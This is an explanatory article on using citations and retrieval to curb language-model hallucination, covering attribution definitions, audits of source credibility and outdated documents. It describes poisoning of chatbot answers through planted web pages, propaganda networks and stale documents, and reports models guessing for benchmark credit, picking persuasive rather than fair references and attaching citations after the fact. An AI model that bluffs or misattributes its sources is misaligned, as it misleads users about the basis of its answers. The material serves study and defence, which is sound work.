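# Citing sources in language model answers as a remedy for hallucination

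## Citing sources as a remedy for invented facts

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. These models write fluently about almost anything, but some of what they write is false. A statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination if it is false or has no basis in the material the model received. One widespread remedy is to have the model answer from documents and support each statement with a visible link, reference or quotation that points to a source. Many systems also show how recent the source is.

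### Why models state false things

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a vast body of text. Spelling follows patterns, and a model can learn them. Birthdays follow none, so a model either met the date often enough to retain it or has nothing to go on. To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into valid ones (V) and erroneous ones (E) and imagine a sorting test. Half the items are valid and half are errors picked at random, and the model sorts them by whether it gives an item a probability above 1/|E|. They prove that

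error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from actual frequencies. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, and since every birthday has 364 wrong dates, |V|/|E| is small too. A model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones will therefore write wrong ones, even if every sentence it learned from was true. (A model that always replied "I don't know" would escape, at the price of a large δ.) A rule of thumb follows: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

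Developers then train the model further, partly to stop this, but the tests they aim for reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so guessing would help only a model that was more than 90% confident.

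*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews proposed explanations for hallucination and notes that human raters may add to the problem, since they tend to prefer answers that agree with them. It also covers a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. Kalai and colleagues object that a program never hallucinates if it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know". Both can be right if declining to answer counts as avoiding hallucination, which is probably the more useful reading for someone building a system.

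Some false statements in model answers were true when the training text was written. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, and it may have no information about later events. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a June 2026 cutoff for a model released on September 1, 2026, so the model was about two months behind at release. A model's information can also be older than its published cutoff suggests. *Dated Data* (2024) compared how well models predicted successive versions of the same resource, such as Wikipedia, and took the version they predicted best as the effective cutoff. For many models this differed drastically from the reported date, partly because recent copies of the web contain a lot of old text. *LLMLagBench* (2025) put the effective cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at September 2023, ten months before the declared one. The model gave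 its own cutoff as September 2021, yet still attempted questions about events too recent for its training text to cover.

### Answering from documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system first searches for documents, and the model then writes its answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), when there was no good way to show where a model's output came from or to update the model's knowledge.

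An experiment by Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, shows the steps in a simple form. They split their documents into passages of roughly 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Given a question, such as who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, a search function ranks the passages by the words they share with the question and returns the best five. The program numbers these passages and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives, along with the question and instructions to use only the numbered passages, end every sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages don't contain enough information. The model then writes its answer. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes stages that fuller systems add, including rewriting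 the question before the search, discarding weak passages after it, and correcting the finished answer against the passages that remain.

Plain RAG gives the model sources but doesn't show the reader which source supports which sentence, as Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers. Citations have to be added, and developers have several methods for doing this.

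### Early history, 2021 to 2023

OpenAI's WebGPT was one of the first systems to search the web and cite what it found. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 to use a text-only browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll and copy extracts, from which it then had to compose its answer. Human judges preferred its best answers to answers written by people using the same browser 56% of the time. DeepMind's GopherCite followed in March 2022. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, used Google Search and constrained the model to quote word for word, so that raters could check a claim without reading a whole page. Raters found 80% of its answers to short factual questions both plausible and supported, and 67% of its answers to questions that called for an explanation. Chatbots then adopted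 search. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) already mentions Bing Chat and ChatGPT's browsing function, and by 2026 Zhao and colleagues described live web search as common in chatbots.

### How citation should reduce harm

Citation should help in two ways, by preventing errors and by exposing the ones that remain.

Working from a text helps a model avoid inventing facts. If the search finds the right page, the model only has to read and restate it, so an obscure person's birthday becomes about as easy as Einstein's. Kalai and colleagues accept that a number of studies have found fewer hallucinations with search. They add that guessing is still rewarded when the search finds nothing conclusive, and that search may not help with tasks such as counting the letters in a word. Retrieval can also introduce errors, and Zhao and colleagues describe how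 irrelevant or outdated passages mislead the model. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT's remaining inventions were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources, and rarely wild fabrications.

A citation exposes an invented fact only if the reader opens the source and compares it with the answer, which is easier than checking a claim that has no source. Nakano and colleagues relied on this when they trained WebGPT, since a rater can judge whether a few extracts support a sentence without researching the subject. They warned, however, that citations made WebGPT's answers appear more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on them too much. They also noted that their training rewarded the model for picking references that raters would find convincing, even if these did not represent the evidence fairly. A citation that nobody opens could therefore leave a reader worse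 off than no citation, and only studies of actual readers can measure how often that happens.

Dates help in two ways with facts that change. Searching recent documents gets around the model's knowledge cutoff, and printing a source's date lets a reader notice that a page on tax rates is older than the last budget. A stale source is a real source that its publisher has withdrawn or taken offline, or that a newer source has superseded. The answer can also carry an as-of date, the date up to which it is meant to be correct.

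### Four properties of a cited statement

Suppose a chatbot answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites a source. The statement may be true, the source may exist, and the source may support the statement, meaning that someone who reads only the source would agree that it contains the statement. The model may also have relied on the source rather than writing from memory and attaching a suitable page afterwards.

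People often confuse these. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the Berlin example to distinguish them in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A wrong answer, Bonn (the West German capital until 1990), completes the distinction.

| Answer, and what lies behind the citation | True | Source exists | Source supports it | Model relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, taken from a page that gives Berlin as the capital | yes | yes | yes | yes |
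| Berlin, from memory, with the same page attached afterwards | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Berlin, from memory, citing a page that nobody ever wrote | yes | no | no | no |
| Bonn, from memory, citing a page on Berlin's nightlife | no | yes | no | no |
| Bonn, from memory, citing an undated scan of an old atlas that gives Bonn | no | yes | yes | no |
| Bonn, from a misreading of a page on the change of capital | no | yes | no | yes |

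Support and reliance both require a source that exists. Apart from that, the properties can vary independently, and in practice they do. In a 2023 test that Li and colleagues cite, ChatGPT's answers were right or partly right about half the time, but only 14% of the references it suggested existed.

GopherCite produced the classic examples of answers that are supported by a source but false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page on the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues tested the system on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract false answers. Raters judged 59% of its responses plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful. Part of the problem was that the system had to quote a source, and few pages explain that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so it had little to quote for the true answer.

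Reliance is the hardest property to see, because the top two rows of the table look identical on the screen. Wallat and colleagues devised a test for it and ran it on Command R+, a model Cohere trained for RAG. After the model answered a question, they copied a short phrase from the answer into a retrieved passage it had not cited, then asked again. When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered passage 57% of the time. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. They then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt. Citations switched in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions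 about Wikipedia articles, and for 2.9% on a set drawn from other web pages.

These results show that the models often placed citations by matching words, but not that the answers came from memory. A model could have read the Ledger article, written from it and then attached the wrong citation to the sentence. The figures also come from one 2024 model and one small open model, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

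A citation is faithful if the model relied on the cited source. Wallat and colleagues use the term more strictly and also require the source to support the statement. If the source does support the statement, reliance may not matter much to a reader who opens the page and understands it. But Wallat and colleagues are concerned with law and medicine, where the documents are hard to read and a citation partly assures the reader about how the answer was produced.

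### Attributable to Identified Sources

Most evaluations concentrate on support, and the best-known definition of it comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call it Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. It applies to a statement *s* read at a time *t*, and it sets two conditions:

1. Along with *s*, the system provides a set of parts *P* of some body of documents, for instance a paragraph from Wikipedia.
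2. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*", taking *s* as spoken at time *t*.

One of their examples uses a paragraph that gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The paragraph supports the statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, because the definition allows the hearer to do the subtraction. "He was 25 years old" does not qualify as it stands, because it doesn't identify the person or the time, so an evaluator first has to complete it from the conversation. The time *t* matters for a sentence like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago". Harrison died in November 2001, so the same paragraph supports the sentence in 2021 but would not have supported it in 2010.

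People can disagree about what a generic hearer would accept as supported by a source. For example, suppose a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. It supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes only for someone who knows that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues list this case among those that evaluators may find difficult.

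AIS deliberately does not measure truth. Rashkin and colleagues take the source as given and leave its quality to other measures, so an accurate report of a bad page passes. For example, the claim that Bonn is Germany's capital passes if the source is an undated scan of an old atlas. If the scan were marked "1985", a careful reader would no longer agree that, according to this atlas, Bonn is the capital today. A source's date therefore affects what the source can support, which is a reason to store and show the date.

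An answer is grounded if the sources cited for each factual statement support that statement. A grounded answer can still be false if its sources are wrong.

### The steps for a builder or an assessor

A builder first decides which sources the system may use, because a model that accurately quotes a bad page still produces a false statement with a citation. The builder then dates the sources and the answer, and attaches a source to each statement. Next, the builder checks whether each cited source exists and supports the statement, and how often real sources fail to support the statements they are cited for in systems people already use. Even a system that passes these checks may not help anyone, so the builder also has to find out whether its readers end up with fewer false beliefs.

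The remaining steps concern people and organisations. The model developer trains the model and usually supplies its search and citation functions. A data provider, such as a publisher or search index operator, supplies the material cited, and a deployer offers the system to users for its own purpose. These three parties must divide the work and settle who is liable when a cited answer is false. An assessor follows the same steps for someone else's system, often with access only to the answers and their links.

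## Choosing sources that can be trusted

In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary Google shows above its search results, presented "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact and cited an April Fool's story (Shao, 2025, *New sources of inaccuracy?*). The page existed and supported the statement, so checking the citation would not have caught the error. The builder therefore has to keep such pages from reaching the model.

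### How a bad page gets into an answer

A search function can return only the pages in its index, the stored copy of the web that it searches. Programs called crawlers collect those pages, and publishers can ask a crawler to stay away. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* tested eight chatbots, five of which had crawlers with publicly known names, so publishers could block them. Some chatbots still retrieved material from publishers that had blocked their crawlers. A block that works can make the index worse, because it removes a careful newspaper but leaves in propaganda sites, whose operators want chatbots to find them.

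The search function then ranks what it finds. Relevance and popularity are much easier to compute than truth, and an industry helps websites improve on both. Chatbots seem to keep much of the resulting order. In *Study of 800K AI Responses*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, 99.5% of citations to the review site Trustpilot came through ordinary search ranking. Whatever raises a page's search ranking can probably also help it appear in a chatbot's answer.

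On popular topics, good pages usually outnumber bad ones. But if only one page addresses a question, it ranks first even if it is bad. Researchers call this shortage of pages a data void. One opened when the British retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and its official website disappeared. Customers kept searching for it, scammers put up copies of the site, and ChatGPT recommended the copies when asked for popular Russell & Bromley bags, according to Futurism's *ChatGPT caught recommending scam products*. In politics, a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, shows that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

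The wording of a question can also create a void. A shopper who asks for a brand's Portuguese website assumes there is one. If there isn't, any page that matches the question is fake.

### Kinds of bad source

Jokes are hard to filter by site, because an otherwise serious site can publish an April Fools' story. A passage taken from a forum discussion also loses the replies that would have shown it was a joke. Chatbots use forums a lot. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) counted 220 citations of Reddit in 600 chats with GPT-4o. Only Wikipedia was cited more often.

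Fake shops copy a real brand's name and design to take money or card details. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Perplexity called an unrelated site the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. Scammers now use AI to make such copies quickly, and CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) warns that AI shopping agents often can't tell fake stores from real ones.

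Some people write pages specifically to influence chatbots. To show how easy this is, a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users, falsely, that the journalist was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a fuller test by Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools. Ahrefs made up a brand called Xarumei, gave it a website and asked several AI tools 56 questions about it. ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 answered 53 or 54 correctly, while Perplexity failed about 40% and confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. Ahrefs then planted conflicting accounts of the brand. Five of the tools followed an article on Medium, a site where anyone can publish, over the brand's official FAQ. The models tested predate GPT-6, and newer ones may do better.

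Propaganda networks do the same on a far larger scale. A Moscow-based network named Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, says the network aims to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In 480 chats about the war in Ukraine, Vykopal and colleagues found around 130 citations of disinformation sites, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian outlets such as News Pravda.

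Machine-written pages could also cite each other until a false story looks well established. The closest documented case is a network of 167 websites run by John Mark Dougan, which published AI-generated articles under names such as "Boston Times" and "Flagstaff Post". In a 2024 NewsGuard test of 19 false stories from this network, 152 of 570 chatbot answers repeated the story as fact and another 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*. The chatbots mistook machine-written sites for local newspapers, but the test didn't measure how much the sites gained by citing one another.

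### What the audits found

Vykopal and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of how often assistants cite unreliable pages. They took 100 claims from fact-checking articles, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues in various countries. They put each claim into six prompts, three written as if by a user checking the claim and three as if by a user who already believed it. In the second half of 2025, they entered the prompts in the ordinary web interfaces of four assistants, with search switched on. They looked up each cited site in Media Bias/Fact Check, a database that rates about 8,000 sites, and added categories of their own, such as government sites (credible) and social media (mixed).

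| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources cited per chat | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Citations to credible sites | 75.2% | 71.4% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
| Citations to non-credible sites | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Chats with disinformation sources | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |

The rates in the third row are low per citation, but readers see whole answers, which can cite many sources. With 20 sources per chat, even a 2% rate adds up, and about one in seven GPT-5 chats contained a disinformation source. When Qwen Chat cited a non-credible site, around 60% of the factual statements in that answer relied on such sites.

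Some features of the design make the assistants look better than they might elsewhere. Every claim came from a fact-checking article, so good pages on it existed, and about 89% of chats with the two OpenAI models cited at least one fact-checking site. The rates also leave out unrated sites, such as newly created fake ones. But the credibility ratings can also make the assistants look worse. The non-credible site that GPT-5 cited most often was the Russian foreign ministry's, which is a good source for what the ministry claims.

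GPT-5 switched to its slower "thinking" mode in 58 of its 600 chats. In those, 85.8% of citations went to credible sites, compared with 69.8% in the rest. Thinking may help a model choose credible sources, but the mode was used only on questions that triggered GPT-5 to switch, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

The results for shopping are very different. In September 2026 Podqi, a firm that protects brands against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, whether they shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. It collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a brand, sold suspected counterfeits or was an abandoned domain that a scammer could take over. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that such sites appeared in 15%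 of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% included it without comment and only 9% warned the shopper away, so roughly one in twenty of all answers recommended a risky site.

The voids described above show up here. Questions about regional sites and international delivery produced risky sites in 16% of answers, and risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for small ones, according to Antipov. The overall share fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month, so a single figure for a chatbot can quickly go out of date. Podqi also sells protection against the problem it measured, and its prepared questions can't show how many people lost money.

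Perplexity had the best sources in the first audit and the worst in the second. The product may have changed in the year between them, but the subject of the questions probably matters more. Fact-checkers write about viral falsehoods, and a cautious search finds their articles. Hardly anyone writes about which website is a small brand's real shop. An assessor needs to test a system on the questions its users ask, because a good score on news is weak evidence of how well the system chooses sources for shopping.

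The most informative recent test on news comes from NPR and NewsGuard. In July 2026 they asked six chatbots with web access about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them, using one neutral and one leading question for each story. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. NPR also checked the links on the first page of ordinary search results, and these failed to challenge the false story more often than the chatbots did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either overall. Google's debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed most of the time. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The test is small, with 30 questions, but few others compare chatbots with what people would otherwise use.

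Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. On elections, 90% of answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so more than half of all the election answers must have failed only for bias or sources, where judgements differ more. Forum AI's accuracy scores ranged from 91.1% for ChatGPT to 57.1% for Grok, with Gemini at 75.4% and Claude at 58.9%, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*.

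Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. This is a count, not a rate, so it isn't comparable with the percentages above. Some chatbots later corrected themselves and cited Full Fact's articles, but others still gave false answers after Full Fact had published them.

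### What a builder can do, and what it costs

These audits compare finished products, whose makers rarely disclose how they filter sources. They can suggest which measures help but can't isolate the effect of any one measure.

The strictest measure is an approved list, which restricts the search to sites that someone has vetted. It works well for a narrow subject. A hospital can list its own guidelines, and a shopping assistant can store each brand's official address, which would have prevented the Stüssy answer. On the open web, a list reduces coverage. Vykopal and colleagues found that, for local claims, cited sources supported 83% of GPT-5's statements, but credible sources supported only 64%. A strict list would have left about one statement in five without a source, including many that were true. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about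 conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish. A list compiled by English speakers would probably miss those sources.

Someone must also be responsible for maintaining the list of trusted sites, because domains can lapse or change hands and vetted pages can go out of date. Choosing the sites also takes judgement, and Vykopal and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings they used may reflect regional or cultural biases.

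A less strict option is to keep the open web but rank reliable sites higher. Perplexity cited six sources per chat to GPT-5's twenty, and its results on viral falsehoods suggest that citing fewer, better sources can work. However, honest but little-known sites rank lower along with the bad ones. Ranking also doesn't help when the search finds only one page, so a builder needs to set a minimum standard below which the system discards a page, even if that leaves no sources.

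### Corroboration, and three copies of one story

A builder can require several independent sources before the model states something as fact. This would stop many planted pages. In an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl, AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026). But the rule only works if the sources are independent, and a program that just counts websites doesn't check that.

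One of the false stories in NPR's test shows why. It claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed it to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine, and a network of pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread it.

Suppose a system requires three sources for a claim, and its search returns three of these websites. The first names *Le Point*, the second refers to "French media", and the third links to the first. The system accepts the claim, but all three pages copied the same video, so the second and third add no evidence. If the video is false, all three pages are wrong. If each page has a one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is also one in ten, rather than the one in a thousand it would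 be if their errors were independent.

To fix the rule, the system has to count origins instead of pages. It looks for the source that each page names, groups pages that share an origin, an owner or long stretches of wording, and counts each group once. Here that leaves one group, so the claim fails. Checking the original source is better still. A search of *Le Point* finds no such report, which is stronger evidence than any number of copies. Pages that name no origin should not count as independent, because a language model can reword a story so thoroughly that a text comparison won't detect the copying.

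Requiring more than one independent source takes extra searches and time, and it rejects true statements that have only one origin, such as a newspaper's exclusive or a town council's decision to close a road. A sensible exception is to accept a single source when it has authority over the fact, as the council does over its roads. The system then has to check that the page belongs to the council, since fake shops exploit this kind of trust.

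### Showing disagreement or declining to answer

When good sources conflict, a chatbot can report the disagreement and identify who holds each view. For example, when NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers appeared to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Readers learn far more from that reply than from a number with a link.

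The position of the warning matters. Meta AI mentioned that it could find no official confirmation of the story about Ukrainian soldiers, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer, after presenting the claim as a magazine report. Wack doubted that such a late caveat excuses the answer. Another risk is false balance, where a planted page gets as much space as a reliable one. A builder can reduce this risk by applying the same minimum standard and count of origins before presenting two sides.

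If no source passes, the system can decline to answer. NewsGuard's yearly audits give a rough idea of the trade-off between avoiding false answers and giving good ones. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of questions that chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero, while the share they answered with a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, The Decoder reported. The share they answered without repeating the false claim grew from 51% to 65%, so users also got more good answers. But among the questions that chatbots did answer, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, so answering more questions can't fully explain the increase in false claims. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the other major change that year was that developers had given the chatbots access to the web.

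Declining to answer fails users with a legitimate question, and it can also serve a censor. In August 2026 NewsGuard found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*). A system that declines is more useful if it tells the user what it searched for, what was missing and where to ask instead. If a shop's official website has closed, for example, the system could name the company that bought the brand.

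Audits also differ in how they score refusals. In its 2024 test of the Dougan network, NewsGuard counted 144 refusals as free of misinformation, but in its 2026 audit of Chinese chatbots it counted refusals as failures to debunk. A cautious system that often refuses would score well in the first and badly in the second, so anyone comparing scores should first check how each audit counted refusals.

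## Dating the sources and the answer

A reliable page that fully supports a statement can still mislead readers if the fact has changed since the page was written. Most US taxpayers subtract a fixed amount, the standard deduction, from their income before calculating their tax. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) first set it at $15,000 for a single person in tax year 2025. A law passed in July 2025 raised it to $15,750 for the same year, according to Columbia Gorge News. Bloomberg Law's *IRS Rev. Proc.: 2026 Inflation-Adjusted Tax Items Following OBBBA* (2025) reports that the IRS then modified its earlier document, Revenue Procedure 2024-40. A chatbot that cites the original version for $15,000 gives the wrong amount even though its source is official.

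### Five dates

Suppose an unmarried person asks a chatbot in March 2026 how much to deduct on a 2025 tax return, and the search finds a tax adviser's page. The page is invented to show the five dates that matter.

| Date | What it records | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | When the fact changed | July 2025, when the law raised the deduction |
| First publication | When the page first appeared | November 2024, giving $15,000 |
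| Last revision | When the publisher last edited the page | August 2025, when the adviser corrected it to $15,750 |
| Copy in the index | When the crawler stored the page | June 2025, still giving $15,000 |
| Answer | When the chatbot replied | March 2026 |

The chatbot reads the June copy and answers $15,000. If it takes the revision date from the live page, it prints "updated August 2025" next to a figure that the adviser deleted in August.

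Choosing the newest official document would produce a different error. The IRS (2025) announced new amounts on 9 October, but they apply to tax year 2026, which people report in 2027. Fox Business' *IRS reveals 2026 tax adjustments with changes from 'big, beautiful bill'* gives $16,100 for 2026 and $15,750 for 2025 in neighbouring sentences, so a model can easily pick the wrong one. The right source is the page where the IRS lists the amounts for 2025.

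A system needs to store the period each figure covers as well as the date the figure changed. The law dates from July, but the new amount applies to all of 2025.

### Deciding whether to search

A system can search for every question, search only when it finds signs such as the word "current", or let the model decide whether it needs fresh material. Models don't always decide well. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet web access and asked it about consumer electronics. For most requests for information and most shopping requests, it returned no links until the prompt told it to search. That does little harm if the question is how OLED televisions work, but someone who wants to buy earphones nearby needs current pages.

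A model's memory is weakest on recent changes. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested 12 models on medical advice that later guidance had reversed. Without search, all of them did almost perfectly on reversals from years before their training. On recent reversals, GPT-4o scored 76% and Claude Opus 4.5 87%.

### What an outdated document does to an answer

Searching can also lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 facts that had changed in medicine, law, software and online platform rules. They gave models an outdated document on each fact and counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly without it. The document alone led a Llama model to a wrong answer 30% of the time and a Qwen model 37% of the time. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document over its prior knowledge, the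 rates rose to 66% and 75%. Developers often include an instruction like this to stop the model from answering from memory. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document.

Four open models followed up-to-date documents 97–100% of the time. So models tend to follow a document when it conflicts with their memory, which works well only if the document is more current.

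Showing the models a date changed their answers only modestly. For 50 of the changes, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and varied only the date of the question, so that the advice was valid in one version and out of date in the other. If the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. Dates alone probably helped little because a guideline's date doesn't show whether anyone has replaced it. This part of the study used only Qwen and Llama models, and newer models may infer more from dates.

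A search often returns the old and new versions together. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with facts that had changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. Given the right passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama-3.1-70B answered 93% of questions correctly and 4% wrongly. Adding one outdated passage lowered correct answers to 81% and raised wrong ones to 15%, although every passage had a date and the prompt told the model to prefer the newest. Putting the newest passage first raised Llama's correct answers to 88%. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, however, that order gave 41% correct and the reverse order 62%, so a builder has to test the order on the model in use.

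Retrieving more text doesn't solve the problem. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) increased the retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens in a test of 100 questions. The model lost a net 10 correct answers on the 74 questions with an older, conflicting value, and 3 on the 26 without one. These losses are similar as a share of each group (about 14% and 12%), so the extra text may have hurt accuracy regardless of any conflict.

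### Reading dates and ranking by them

A system can filter pages by date only if it can find their dates. Chen and colleagues looked for dates in each page's metadata, in structured fields such as "datePublished" and "dateModified", and in the visible text. If they found several, they preferred the publication date, which can make a recently corrected page look old. They could date 93% of the electronics pages that GPT-4o cited, but only 43% of the car pages that Perplexity cited. A filter that required a date would have discarded most of those car pages.

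Among pages with dates, the AI tools cited newer material than Google's top results. The median age of electronics pages was 62 to 90 days, depending on the tool, compared with 130 days for Google. For pages about cars, it was 148 to 217 days, compared with 493. The questions were requests for product rankings, where newer pages are usually better. The undated pages could be much older.

A system can rank old pages lower instead of discarding them. When Ouyang and colleagues did this, the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with the right document also fell, from 87% to 70%. Ahmed and colleagues combined relevance and date in one score, and the rate at which outdated documents overturned right answers fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents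 up the ranking.

Publishers can exploit a preference for new pages, because fixing a typo is enough to reset a "last updated" stamp. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, for this preference. The models ranked 100 passages by relevance, then ranked them again after the researchers added invented publication dates, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one. The top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, and one passage moved 95 places.

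The average effect is small compared with ranking purely by date, which would have made the top ten 90 years newer. Some of it may come from reshuffling alone rather than a preference for new pages, because the top ten started with the earliest dates and any reshuffling would make it newer. But when Fang and colleagues had models choose between equally relevant passages, invented dates reversed up to a quarter of the choices. A date that looks recent can therefore decide which of two similar pages a system cites.

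A crawler that keeps earlier copies of a page can check whether a revision changed anything important. Ouyang and colleagues compared successive versions of Wikipedia articles and trained a small model that recognised factual changes with 96.8% accuracy. A system could then ignore a new date if the facts on the page had not changed.

### Replaced and retracted documents

A more direct solution is to record when each fact or document stops being valid. Zep, a memory system for AI agents, does this by adding an end date to an old fact when a newer one supersedes it, according to *Deep Research* (2025).

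Such records have gaps, which can mislead a judge model, a language model that checks another model's answers. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, using answers that cited replaced internet standards. They removed 24 of 48 replacements from the record, so that it listed those 24 replaced standards as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations from the titles, dates and abstracts alone, but only one when it was also given the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for these three models, but also brought back false alarms about standards still in force.

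A simple lookup, with no language model, finds every replacement in the record. A builder can therefore run the lookup first and then have the judge compare the documents without seeing the record.

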